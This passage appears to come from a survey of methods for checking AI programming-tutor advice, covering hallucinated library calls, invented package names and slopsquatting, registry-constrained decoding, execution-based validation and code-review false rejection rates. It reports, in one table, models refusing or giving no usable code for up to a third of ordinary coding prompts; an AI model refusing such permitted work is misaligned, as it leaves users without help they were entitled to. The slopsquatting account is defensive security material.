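| `nums.average()` | `nums` is not a module, and the program does not know that it is a list | A tool that works out types |
| `statistics.mean(nums, positive=True)` | `statistics.mean` exists, although it has no `positive` parameter | A list of the function's parameters |
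| `statistics.mean(nums)` | The function and the argument are both valid | A run on `[2, 4, -6]`, which gives 0 instead of 3 |

Python's `inspect` module can list the parameters of many functions. For `statistics.mean` it lists only `data`, so a call that passes `positive=True` must be wrong. It can't list the parameters of some built-in functions, such as `max`. Type checkers get around this with type stubs, separate files that describe each function's parameters and their types.

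Two common type checkers, mypy and Pyright, can also catch `nums.average()` if the code shows that `nums` is a list, but beginners' code often doesn't. In other languages, the official documentation can supply the missing information. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a checker for Android code that builds a table of every public method, including inherited ones. It can check chains, where code calls one method on the result of another. Using the official specification also excludes internal names, whereas `hasattr` accepts `statistics._sum`, a private helper that students have no reason to use.

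In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis tools on code that six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, wrote for three collections of Python tasks that require libraries. The tools flagged between 14% and 85% of the programs with library hallucinations, depending on the tool, model and collection.

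A tool can flag a program without finding the hallucination. The researchers examined 200 failures from each collection by hand to see why mypy or Pyright had flagged the code, and whether any tool of this kind could have found the error.

| Task collection | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 (data science) | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX (varied libraries) | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
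| BigCodeBench (varied libraries) | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The reason matters a lot if the developer sends the tool's error message back to the model to guide the fix, though it may not matter if the tutor only withholds the answer.

Even an ideal tool would miss many of these errors because they depend on the data or on an ambiguous request. Type stubs can also be too vague. For example, NumPy's `random.choice` requires a one-dimensional array, but the stub does not specify this, so a call with a list of pairs passes the check and then fails at runtime.

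False alarms are common too. Only 34% of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged on BigCodeBench contained an error. A tutor that withheld every flagged answer would withhold about two good answers for each bad one.

Getting programs to run proved easier than getting them to give correct answers. Miranda-Pena and colleagues had o3-mini revise programs that had failed. With Pyright's report, the share of GPT-4's DS-1000 programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that gave correct answers rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. Without a report from any tool, o3-mini did slightly better, at 85.3% and 49.3%.

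### Looking up packages in a registry

Professional projects and more advanced courses use packages outside the standard library, so the checker needs a different list. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives an algorithm that starts with the project's manifest, the file that lists the packages it uses. If an import is missing from the manifest, the algorithm queries PyPI or npm. This separates packages that don't exist from real ones the project hasn't declared. A developer can fix an undeclared package by adding a line to the manifest.

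The name in an import can differ from the package name. Python programmers write `import google.protobuf` to use Protocol Buffers, a data format, but they install the package `protobuf`. A checker that looked for `google.protobuf` in the registry could reject correct code, so it needs a table that links import names to packages. But `pip install google-protobuf` is a real error, because `pip` looks for a package with exactly that name.

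### Counting invented packages

Researchers measure package hallucination in two main ways:

rate per mention = mentions of nonexistent packages / all package mentions

rate per answer = answers with at least one nonexistent package / all answers

Suppose ten answers mention 20 packages in total, four of them invented. The hallucination rate per mention is 20%. The rate per answer is 10% if all four are in the same answer, and 40% if they are in four different answers. The rate per answer is closer to what a student experiences, since one invented package can spoil an answer.

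*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) uses "package hallucination rate" for the share of prompts that produce at least one invented package, while most of the other studies in this section use it for the share of package mentions that are invented. A reader who compares percentages without checking the definition can easily mistake a difference in denominator for a difference between models.

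Neither rate shows whether the recommended packages are useful. A model that never recommends a package scores a perfect zero.

### Rates in 2024 and 2026

The best-known figures come from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), a study of 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

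Churilov (2026) repeated the experiment in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, using the same questions and five newer models, which produced 199,840 answers in April 2026. In the corrected results, published in November 2026, the rate was between 3.6% and 5.0% of mentions.

| Model | Rate per mention | Rate per answer | Refusals | Rate per answer without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
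| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate per mention and the best rate per answer, mainly because it gave a refusal or no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. These replies contain no packages, so they lower the rate per answer without making the other answers more reliable. The last column divides the rate per answer by the share of prompts the model answered, which moves GPT-5.4-mini from first place to third.

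Churilov checked whether packages existed by querying PyPI and npm directly on November 7 and 8, 2026, using two sources for each registry. A name counted as absent only if both sources lacked it in two rounds of checks at least 12 hours apart. A package registered after the model's answer still counted as invented.

Earlier versions of the paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, but they used package lists from 2025 and treated import names as package names. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the new checks removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions flagged as invented, and 189 of the 296 were correct imports of real packages. Some of the remaining cases may be the same mistake, because the table that links imports to packages covers only about 1,157 common names.

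The standard library can cause a similar miscount, since modules such as `math` and `json` are not on PyPI. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that ignoring the standard library would have inflated their Python hallucination rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. That maximum occurred when models revised their own answers; the figure for ordinary generation was 7.6 points. Their experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that earlier work overstated Python rates by up to 9.4 points. Churilov's earlier versions used the package lists Spracklen and colleagues had published, and none of the names they counted as invented was a standard library module.

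Most of the improvement since 2024 is in open models. DeepSeek V3.2 now does about as well as the commercial models, but the best result in Churilov's study is practically the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in 2024. All five models invented Python packages more often than JavaScript ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5.13% of Python package mentions were invented, compared with 1.67% for JavaScript.

These figures are for five models without search tools in April 2026, and newer models have appeared since. The questions had been public since January 2025, so some may have been in the models' training data, which would make the rates look too low. Churilov warns that smaller open models may still have rates like those of 2024.

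### Why an invented name is a security risk

An attacker can ask popular models for code, collect the invented package names in their answers, and upload malicious packages under those names, a technique known as slopsquatting. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload. In an example from Krishna and colleagues, a developer asks for code to store passwords safely and receives `import securehashlib`, but no such package exists. If an attacker registers that name, the next developer who gets the same advice can install the package without an error and give the attacker the passwords. The attack depends on models repeating invented names, and Churilov found 104 names that all five models tested had invented. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names that at least one model invented had been registered, one of them with malware.

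### Giving the model registry entries

A registry check finds an invented name after the model has written it. Djire and colleagues tested seven ways to make models write fewer invented names, using eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 tasks in each of four programming languages. The models had to reply with only a list of suitable packages.

Of the seven methods, retrieval added the five best-matching registry entries to the prompt, and self-refinement had the model review and revise its own answer. The other five changed how software chooses each token. The simplest, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The rates below are averages of the eight models' rates per mention.

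| Method | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 25.6% |
| Self-refinement | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 25.6% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

Retrieval cut the overall rate from 29.7% to 18.1%, more than any other method, but raised the JavaScript rate for seven of the eight models. Gemma 1B's JavaScript rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. The researchers suspect a problem with their npm search but did not identify it. Testing retrieval only on Python would not have revealed this increase.

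The paper's abstract reports that retrieval reduced the rate in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but the full results show a reduction in 24. Retrieval had the lowest rate of any method in 19, as the main text states. The main text's claim that retrieval never raised the rate outside JavaScript is a minor error, since Mistral 7B's rate for Rust rose from 18.6% to 20.8%.

Retrieval also helped when the prompt itself contained a false name, as might happen when a student asks a tutor how to use a package that doesn't exist. When Djire and colleagues instructed the models to install and use invented packages, Mistral 7B's hallucination rates rose from 7.6–24.9% to 46.6–76.6%, depending on the language. For Gemma 4B on Python, retrieval reduced the rate under such prompts from 77.2% to 11.4%. Either retrieval or self-refinement had the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations.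 Methods that only change how software picks tokens did much worse, probably because a name in the prompt makes it more likely in the answer.

### Asking the model to check its own names

Self-refinement needs no list of packages. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) tests a version in which the model writes code and then checks whether each external package in it exists. If the model decides that one does not, it is instructed to avoid that name and writes a new answer, up to three times.

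Self-refinement is weakest at the checking step because a model tends to miss its own mistakes, though how often varies a lot between models. In experiments by Djire and colleagues, self-refinement cut Llama 8B's rate for Python from 24.5% to 10.8%, but more than doubled DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's, from 12.6% to 26.4%. A registry query directly shows whether a package exists, so a developer with access to the registry has little reason to rely on the model's answer.

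Zheng and colleagues found modest effects in Rust, whose packages are called crates. They gave models 2,794 programming tasks and compared three open models with and without help. The retrieval version added five crates to the prompt and a short list of standard library modules that models often misused.

| Model | No help | Retrieval | Self-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 21.92% | 20.00% | 18.66% |
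| OpenCoder | 19.28% | 18.32% | 17.06% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.07% | 20.41% | 17.76% |

Retrieval probably helped much more with Rust in the other study because the task was different. Djire and colleagues asked for a list of packages, so the model could copy names from the prompt. Zheng and colleagues asked for code and counted any unknown name as an error if it appeared where a crate name can go. Of these errors, 45% were real modules that the model had referred to incorrectly, such as `thread` where Rust required `std::thread`. A list of suitable crates does little to prevent such mistakes.

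It also means that the study's overall rate of 22.2%, across six models, cannot be compared with the rates for Python packages. The true rate of invented crates may be much lower. Besides the misused modules, the ten most frequent "invented crates" include `tu32`, `thashset` and `trefcell`, which are the Rust names `u32`, `HashSet` and `RefCell` in lower case with a stray "t" in front. These look more like errors in the software that extracted the names than something the models wrote.

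### Allowing only listed names

A developer who controls how the model generates text can prevent it from writing unlisted names. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this for Python packages. The software checks the output for `pip install` inside a code block and leaves generation unchanged until that command appears.

When the package name begins, PackMonitor compares each possible next token with a list of 706,618 names from PyPI. It allows a token only if the text so far, plus that token, is still the beginning of a listed name. The name can end only where a listed name ends. If p(v) is the model's original probability for token v, and A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

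q(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u) if v is in A, and 0 otherwise

The sum covers every token u in A, so the allowed probabilities again add up to 1.

Suppose the list contains only `protobuf`, `google-auth` and `google-pasta`, and the model has already written `google-`. Its next token might be `protobuf` with a probability of 0.70, `auth` with 0.20, `pasta` with 0.05, or something else with 0.05. Only `auth` and `pasta` lead to a listed name, so PackMonitor removes every other option, and their probabilities become 0.20/0.25 = 0.80 and 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. The model can no longer write the invented name `google-protobuf`, but it also cannot go back and write `protobuf`, so it will name a real package that the student doesn't need.

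In tests on five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 3.3% to 8.4% of the packages recommended under ordinary generation did not exist. With PackMonitor, the figure was zero for every model, which the design guarantees as long as the list is accurate. Answers took 7% to 28% longer to generate, and the models' scores on a standard programming test did not change. However, that is a weak test of side effects because PackMonitor does nothing until the model writes an installation command.

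Because of the same restriction, the tested version does not check package names in import statements such as `import securehashlib`, in files that list a project's packages, or in recommendations written as ordinary sentences. New packages also remain unavailable until the developer updates the list.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tried a broader version of the method that also restricted function names and parameters. They built the rules automatically from library documentation and tested three small open models. For Granite 3B on the data science tasks, the share of answers that failed because of nonexistent features fell from 10.4% to 6.7%, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 8.9% to 6.5%. For Gemma 2 2B, failures from nonexistent features became more common.

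One cause was incomplete documentation, which made the rules reject some valid code. In another case, the restriction removed an invented parameter from a plotting call, but the real parameters the model used instead still gave the wrong answer. A list of package names is much easier to get right than a complete description of how to use every function.

### Real packages that are wrong or unsafe

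Registry checks also fail if an attacker registers an invented name. Spracklen and colleagues point out that comparing names with a list of known packages cannot reveal an attack once the malicious package is on the list. PackMonitor would then allow the name too.

Even without an attack, a familiar name can belong to an unrelated project. Krishna and colleagues note that `langchain` in the Ruby registry does not appear to be affiliated with the LangChain project, whose official Ruby package is `langchainrb`. They also found a harmless package called `arangodb` that a security engineer had registered to keep attackers from using the name. Its description begins "Do not use this!", but it would pass a check that tests only whether the package exists.

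Churilov found that the five models suggested at least 23 package names previously used for malware. The registries had removed the malicious packages, but npm had replaced 13 with placeholders, so those names still exist.

A developer can also check when a package was first uploaded. Krishna and colleagues count a package as hallucinated if it first appeared after the model's training data cutoff, because the model cannot have learned about it. An assistant could flag such packages and ask for human approval. This would also flag some legitimate new packages, especially if the assistant can search the web, and it would miss malware uploaded before that cutoff.

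An introductory course can avoid most of this trouble by checking recommendations against a short list of instructor-approved packages instead of the whole registry, and rejecting anything not on the list. PackMonitor can use a custom list in this way. A course that uses Protocol Buffers would list `protobuf` but not `google-pasta`.

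## Running code to test advice before the student sees it

A name lookup accepts `statistics.mean(nums)` as a fix for `average_positive`, even though the call gives the wrong answer for `[2, 4, -6]`. An execution check catches mistakes like this by running the code.

### Turning advice into something to run

The tutor's software first has to turn the advice into code. It can apply a suggested fix to the student's program, call a function whose result the model has predicted, or run a test that the student's program should fail.

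It then runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the code away from other files and programs. The run also needs a time limit, since beginners' programs often contain endless loops. Only some chat assistants have their own sandbox. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) describes a class demonstration in which Gemini wrote and ran Python code for a plot, while the models on another platform replied that they had no sandbox. Most of the students had never come across the idea of a sandbox.

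Some advice is much easier to run than the rest:

| Advice about `average_positive` | What to run | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| "`average_positive([2, 4])` returns 4." | That call | It returns 3, so the advice is false |
| "Change the last line to `return total / count`." | The changed program | It crashes, because nothing defines `count` |
| "Your function should return 2 for `[2, -2]`, but it doesn't." | The student's function and the reference solution | They return 1 and 2, so the advice is right |
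| "Your loop skips the last element." | The function, on a list whose last number matters | The output refutes the claim, but somebody has to choose the list |
| "This will be slow on large lists." | Timed runs on long lists | The result depends on what counts as slow and large |
| "Choose a clearer name than `n`." | Nothing | No output could settle it |

A complete fix is the easiest kind of advice to test, because most courses already have tests for their exercises. But a model could write a fix that passes and still explain the bug incorrectly, for example by correcting the divisor but telling the student that the loop skipped an element. *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's feedback with its corrected programs. On one exercise, 31.8% of the replies mentioned unrelated problems when the corrected program passed the tests, compared with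 50.0% when it failed. On other exercises, replies mentioned unrelated problems more often when the program passed, so a working fix was not a reliable sign of accurate feedback.

Hints for the next step are harder to test, because the program is supposed to be unfinished. Birillo and colleagues' JetBrains system trims its code hints using static analysis, which doesn't run the code. A developer could add a check that the student's program still compiles and passes as many tests as before once the hint is applied. The useful hint `count = 0` would pass this check, but so would a useless one like `colour = 0`. The check also wouldn't work on hints written in ordinary sentences, because they contain no code to run.

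### A second model in the role of the student

One way to test a hint in words is to see whether somebody can repair the program with its help. Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, gave this job to a second language model. Their method has five steps:

1. Software runs the student's program on the exercise's tests and records the first failure, with the input, the program's output and the correct output.
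2. GPT-4 writes ten corrected versions of the program. Software keeps those that pass every test and picks the one closest to the student's code. If none passes, the method continues without one.
3. GPT-4 receives the exercise, the student's program, the failed test and the corrected version. It writes a detailed explanation of the bugs, then a one-sentence hint.
4. GPT-3.5 plays the student. It tries to repair the program ten times with the explanation and ten times without it, and software runs all twenty attempts on the tests.
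5. If the results meet an acceptance rule, the real student sees the hint but not the explanation. If not, the process starts again. After three rejections, the student gets no hint.

Let a be the number of successful repairs without the explanation and b the number with it. The method accepts the hint if

b ≥ a, and also either b ≥ 5 or b ≥ a + 2.5

The first condition rejects explanations that make the repair harder. The second requires at least five successful repairs with the explanation, or at least three more than without it. This matters for programs that GPT-3.5 can hardly ever repair. If GPT-3.5 succeeds once with the explanation and once without, the first condition holds, but there is no sign that the explanation helped.

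In one case, a student's function for recognising palindromes reversed the list of letters in place and then compared the list with itself, so it accepted every word. GPT-3.5 repaired the function in two of ten attempts without GPT-4's explanation and in six of ten with it, so the method accepted the hint. In another case, the program had to merge two strings by alternating their letters, and GPT-4's explanation placed the error in the wrong part of the code. Over three rounds, GPT-3.5 repaired the program in eight, six and five attempts without the explanation and in none with it, so the student would have received no hint.

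GPT-3.5 may have produced those zeros by refusing to use the bad explanation rather than by following it and failing. It is instructed to write "Explanation is bad." and stop if anything in the explanation is wrong or confusing. The check therefore relies partly on GPT-3.5's assessment of the explanation, and Phung and colleagues do not report how many failed attempts were refusals of this kind.

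### Fewer bad hints, and fewer hints

Phung and colleagues tested the method on 79 faulty Python programs: 25 for basic algorithms, 24 for a regular-expression exercise and 30 for a data-analysis exercise. Two experienced tutors rated the hints, counting a hint as good if it was correct, informative and easy to understand without giving too much away. Precision is the share of the hints shown that were good.

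| Method | Basic algorithms | Regular expressions | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the exercise and the student's program | 66.0% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| The same, with a failed test | 72.0% | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| The same, with a failed test and a corrected program | 82.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| Full method with the simulated student | 94.7% | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| Human tutors | 92.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
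| *Programs left without a hint by the full method* | *24.0%* | *12.5%* | *26.7%* |

Running code helped even before a hint was written. On basic algorithms, using the failed test and the corrected program raised precision from 66% to 82%, and the simulated student added another 13 percentage points.

The full method left 17 of the 79 programs without a hint. The percentages correspond to about 70 good hints and 8 or 9 bad ones without the simulated student, and about 60 good and 2 or 3 bad with it. The check removed more good hints than bad ones, which may still be worthwhile if a false hint harms a beginner more than no hint.

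Phung and colleagues suggest that a human tutor help the students left without a hint, but these cases are difficult for people too. In the course described in *Closing the Loop*, students could pass an unhelpful AI hint on to an instructor. They did this 16 times and waited 13.5 hours on average, compared with about 20 seconds for an AI hint. A researcher with teaching experience judged only seven of the instructor's 16 replies to be good. Seven of the requests followed an incorrect AI hint, and the instructor's reply was also inadequate in six of them.

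The precision figures come from seven exercises. The regular expression exercise had only one test, so an incorrect repair could easily have passed. The two raters were also the human tutors in the comparison, although neither rated their own hints.

### Why the weaker model was the better validator

Phung and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the simulated student. It left far fewer programs without a hint (3% to 8%), but precision fell to 84.8% on basic algorithms, 93.5% on regular expressions and 93.1% on data analysis. The basic algorithms result is hardly better than the 82.0% without a simulated student.

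The method uses a weaker model for validation because GPT-4 tended to repair the program even when the explanation was wrong. Suppose the explanation for `average_positive` is that the loop skips the last element, but the real bug is the divisor. A strong model uses the exercise description to correct the divisor in all ten attempts, so the false explanation passes. A weaker model is more likely to rewrite the loop as instructed and leave the divisor alone. Its repairs then fail the tests, and the method rejects the hint.

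A good validator therefore has to be a model that can't reliably repair the program without the explanation but can follow the explanation when given it. This could be a problem with current models, since even small ones may repair most beginners' programs without help. If a model succeeds ten times out of ten unaided, the check can still reject an explanation that lowers its success rate, but it can't distinguish a useful explanation from one that has no effect. A developer would have to find a model that often fails on the course's own exercises without help.

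Comparing the two sets of repairs mattered more than the exact thresholds. When the researchers required five successes with the explanation and ignored the attempts without it, precision on basic algorithms fell from 94.7% to 86.8%. The rule b ≥ a alone did about as well as the full rule, with precision between 92.3% and 97.6%.

The method tests the explanation rather than the hint the student sees, so a hint that misstates a correct explanation can still reach the student. Testing the hint directly lowered precision on basic algorithms to 89.3% and raised the share of programs without a hint to 44%, because a one-sentence hint gave GPT-3.5 too little information.

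Success by GPT-3.5 also doesn't show that a beginner would understand the explanation. Models are poor substitutes for students in other ways too. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* reports an earlier finding that GPT-4 does not produce a realistic mix of student bugs unless its prompt describes the common ones and how often they occur. ​

The 2026 paper points out that this comparison involved only one model.

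Later classroom versions left out the simulated student. *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (Phung, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python data science course in which GPT-4 received the output of the student's program and a corrected version, then wrote a hint that went straight to the student. On the same four criteria, experts rated 105 of 139 hints (76%) as good. This is well below the 93.3% for data analysis in the 2023 test, although the exercises were more varied. The system in *Plan More, Debug Less* (Phung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also had no simulated student; it gave 725 hints to students on a similar course. Neither paper gives a reason, but cost and delay are likely ones, since the full method needs 31 model outputs for each try, and up to 93 if the first two tries fail.

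### PROGFEED and tests that nobody ran

A tutor can also give the student a test that the program fails. This is the easiest kind of advice to check. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) shows the effects of skipping that check. Its dataset, PROGFEED, contains 6,693 submissions from 215 students in an introductory Python course in autumn 2025.

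Every submission received pass or fail results from the instructor's tests. After a failed submission, students got nothing more, a test case from GPT-4o-mini or a hint from the same model, by random assignment. Both prompts contained the exercise and the student's code, but not the results of running it. The test-case prompt asked for a test case that would make the code fail, with the expected output and no explanation. The hint prompt asked for a brief hint about one important issue, without code changes or test cases.

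Heickal and Lan later classified the generated tests by whether the student's program and the reference solution passed them. For `average_positive`, the categories look like this:

| Generated test | Student's function returns | Reference solution returns | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[2, -2]` should give 2 | 1 | 2 | Valid: only the student's function fails |
| `[2, -2]` should give 0 | 1 | 2 | False positive: both fail |
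| `[2, 4]` should give 3 | 3 | 3 | No effect: both pass |

Of the tests in the study, 66% were valid, 24% were false positives and 10% had no effect. A false positive can lead a student to break correct code. For example, the average of all the numbers in `[2, -2]` is 0, so a student who tries to satisfy the second test may remove the correct condition `n > 0`.

The hints seem to have been much better. Of the 442 it judged, GPT-4.1 labelled 92.5% helpful, 5.4% vague, 2.0% incorrect and none harmful. These figures are less certain than those for the tests because a model assigned the labels. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and human experts agreed poorly on which feedback contained hallucinations, so the true share of incorrect hints may well be higher than 2.0%.

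Students who received hints also did somewhat better. Their odds of eventually solving the exercise were 2.33 times those of students without AI feedback. If 80% of students succeeded without AI feedback, that ratio would mean about 90% succeeded with hints. Heickal and Lan describe students with hints as more than twice as likely to succeed, which confuses odds with probabilities. At any given attempt, students with hints were about 9% more likely to reach a correct solution. Generated tests had no significant association with eventual success, and students who received them may have taken slightly longer.

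The next submission passed more tests in 34.5% of cases after a hint, 32.7% after a generated test and 31.4% without AI feedback. These differences were not statistically significant.

Heickal and Lan caution that all these results are associations, because students received AI feedback only after a failed submission. The results for tests also combine good and bad tests, so they do not show how well tests would work if they were checked first. Valid tests were associated with higher pass rates but not with fewer further submissions. Heickal and Lan suspect that beginners find it hard to use a counterexample without an explanation.

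### Filtering tests with the reference solution

A few lines of code can sort the tests before students see them:

```python
def classify(student, reference, nums, expected):
    student_fails = student(nums) != expected
    reference_fails = reference(nums) != expected
    if student_fails and reference_fails:
        return "false positive"
    if student_fails:
        return "valid"
    return "no effect"
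```

The tutor would show only valid tests and ask the model to try again whenever it returned anything else. If each new test had an independent 66% chance of being valid, three tries would produce at least one valid test 96% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model that makes an error about an exercise is likely to repeat it. Heickal and Lan propose training models to predict which tests are invalid, but where a reference solution exists, the tutor can run it to check each test directly.

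For real use, the program above should run both functions in a sandbox and handle crashes. It should also allow for rounding, since a correct function returns 0.15000000000000002 for `[0.1, 0.2]`, which Python does not treat as equal to 0.15.

The reference solution is better used to calculate the expected output, so that the model supplies only the input. The false positive "`[2, -2]` should give 0" then becomes the valid test "`[2, -2]` should give 2". *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes this procedure for tests used to train models. Software replaces each test's expected output with the reference solution's output, then drops every test that the faulty program passes.

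Some bad tests still got through because their inputs broke the rules of the task, and they caused correct programs to be rejected. The same could happen with `[-3, -1]`, since every list in the exercise should contain at least one positive number. A reference solution might return 0 for this list while a correct student program divides by zero. Checking each input with `any(n > 0 for n in nums)` would prevent this.

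Exercises with several correct answers need a different comparison. *HoarePrompt* (2025) gives an example in which both 5 and 9 were correct for an input of 10, but the model-written test accepted only 5. The model then used faulty tests as feedback and changed a correct program into an incorrect one. For such exercises, the instructor has to write a function that accepts any correct answer.

### When there is no reference solution

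An instructor who has no reference solution can often write one in minutes. A slow, simple program is enough to calculate expected outputs, and it makes harder tests possible. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) compares two sets of generated tests for one problem. In the first set, a model had to write inputs and outputs together and used only inputs of size 5 or less, so a program that was too slow for the problem passed. The second set, made with another method, used inputs of up to 100,000.

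Other students' work is another source. *DebugTA* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses programs that have passed all the tests on an online practice site. Such a program can still be wrong on an input the tests don't cover, so comparing several is safer than trusting one.

The student's own program cannot supply the expected outputs for the tests. It wrongly returns 1 for `[2, -2]`, so the buggy code would pass a test built from that output.

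If no trusted program exists, a model can write several solutions and several tests, and software can compare them. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, first have the model write test inputs without expected outputs. The model then completes each test several times, and software keeps the most common version. Separately, the model writes a number of solutions and reviews each one. Software runs every solution on every test, groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests, and gives each group a score:

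score = tests passed × √(number of solutions in the group)

A solution from the highest-scoring group takes the place of the reference solution, and software discards the tests it fails.

Suppose a model writes four tests for `average_positive`: `[2, -2]` should give 2, `[2, -2]` should give 0, `[2, 4]` should give 3, and `[5, -1]` should give 5. It also writes five solutions. Three are correct and pass three tests, so their score is 3 × √3, or 5.2. The other two average every number in the list and pass two tests, so their score is 2 × √2, or 2.8. The correct group has the higher score, so it is selected and the false test is discarded.

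But if four of the five solutions average every number, they score 2 × √4 = 4, while the single correct one scores 3. The method then keeps the false test and discards two good ones, so agreement is useful evidence only if the model does not repeat the same mistake.

With GPT-5-mini, the method raised the share of tests that a correct program passed from 61% to 86% on one set of Python tasks and from 70% to 84% on another. The final filter kept at least 95% of the correct tests. These percentages are not comparable with PROGFEED's 66%, because they include tests that would have no effect on a particular student's program. About one test in seven was still wrong, so a tutor without a trusted solution may do better to give a hint instead.

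Taherkhani and colleagues also examined 100 invalid tests from their experiments. The most common cause, at 28%, was a requirement that was not in the task. Another 12% came from unclear or incomplete task descriptions, which an instructor can fix.

### Tutors that run code

Several tutors from 2025 and 2026 run code, but mostly the student's, which gives the model better evidence but doesn't test what it writes. *LeafTutor* (Bochard, Conser and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor with a built-in compiler. Its developers tried it on four faulty Java programs, and it explained three of the faults correctly. The other program crashed because of an invalid array position, and the tutor gave general advice about index calculations but could not find the faulty expression. That exercise also lacked written instructions, which may have contributed to the failure.

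*ACE-TA* (2026) describes a Python tutor that guides students through an exercise in small steps. Software checks the syntax of the student's code and runs it in a sandbox. If the code runs successfully, a language model compares it with a reference snippet and decides whether the student can move on. `average_positive` would run without an error, so the model would have to catch its bug. Execution results can also affect a model's verdict on a program, which the next section covers.

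DebugTA runs some of the code its model writes. For a program with a logical error, it finds a similar accepted solution and has the model rename the variables to match the student's. It then runs the renamed solution on the tests, and repeats the renaming if the solution no longer passes. The model bases its advice on this tested solution, but the advice itself isn't tested before the student sees it. Fu and colleagues had a simulated student follow the advice and measured whether the program improved, but only to evaluate the system.

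Passing tests doesn't show that a student has understood the problem, either. In *SocraticRepair*, Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang (2026) describe a tutor that runs each new version of the student's program and gives the result to the model, but ends the conversation only when the program passes and the student has demonstrated every point in a teaching plan. The plan is the weak part, because 41 of the 52 usable plans that their small trained model wrote for the test programs contained a technical error. Running the student's code could not reveal these errors, because the plan is a list of things to explain.

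Some tutors avoid the problem by basing their advice on test runs. Noller, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Interactive Debugging*, built a tool that compares the lines a program executes in passing and failing tests. It sets breakpoints, which pause the program, at the most suspicious lines. In a trial with eight students, five found this feature effective. The tool would not help much with `average_positive`. The function executes the same lines for `[2, 4]`, where its result is correct, as for `[2, 4, -6]`, where its result is wrong, so the comparison would not single out the divisor.

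## How often models report faults in correct programs

Much of the advice in the last section concerned programs that had failed a test. But a student may also ask about a program that works, and some tutors review every submission. Any fault the model reports in a correct program is a non-existent issue, and a student who believes the report may break the program while trying to fix it.

### False rejection and false acceptance

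A model that judges whether a program does what the exercise asks can be wrong in two ways:

| | Model accepts the program | Model rejects the program |
|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | Right | False rejection |
| Program is buggy | False acceptance | Right |

Suppose a student fixes `average_positive` so that it divides by the number of positive values. If the model reports that the loop skips the last element, that is a false rejection. Approving the original version, which divides by `len(nums)`, would be a false acceptance.

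The false rejection rate is the share of correct programs the model rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of buggy programs it accepts. Neither rate is much use alone, because a model that rejects every program has a false acceptance rate of zero.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both rates on 737 pairs of short Python programs, with one program in each pair labelled correct and the other labelled buggy. The pairs came from three public benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of small programming tasks, and QuixBugs is a set of algorithms with known bugs. The five models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1. Each model received the task description and one program at a time, but no tests.

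With the shortest prompt, the model only had to answer yes or no to whether the program met the requirement. A longer prompt also required an explanation, and the longest required both an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program. The averages below come from Farrag's *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, which later repeated the experiment.

| False rejection, average of five models | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
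|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 34.2% | 46.7% | 55.2% |
| MBPP | 52.9% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| QuixBugs | 38.5% | 45.5% | 56.5% |
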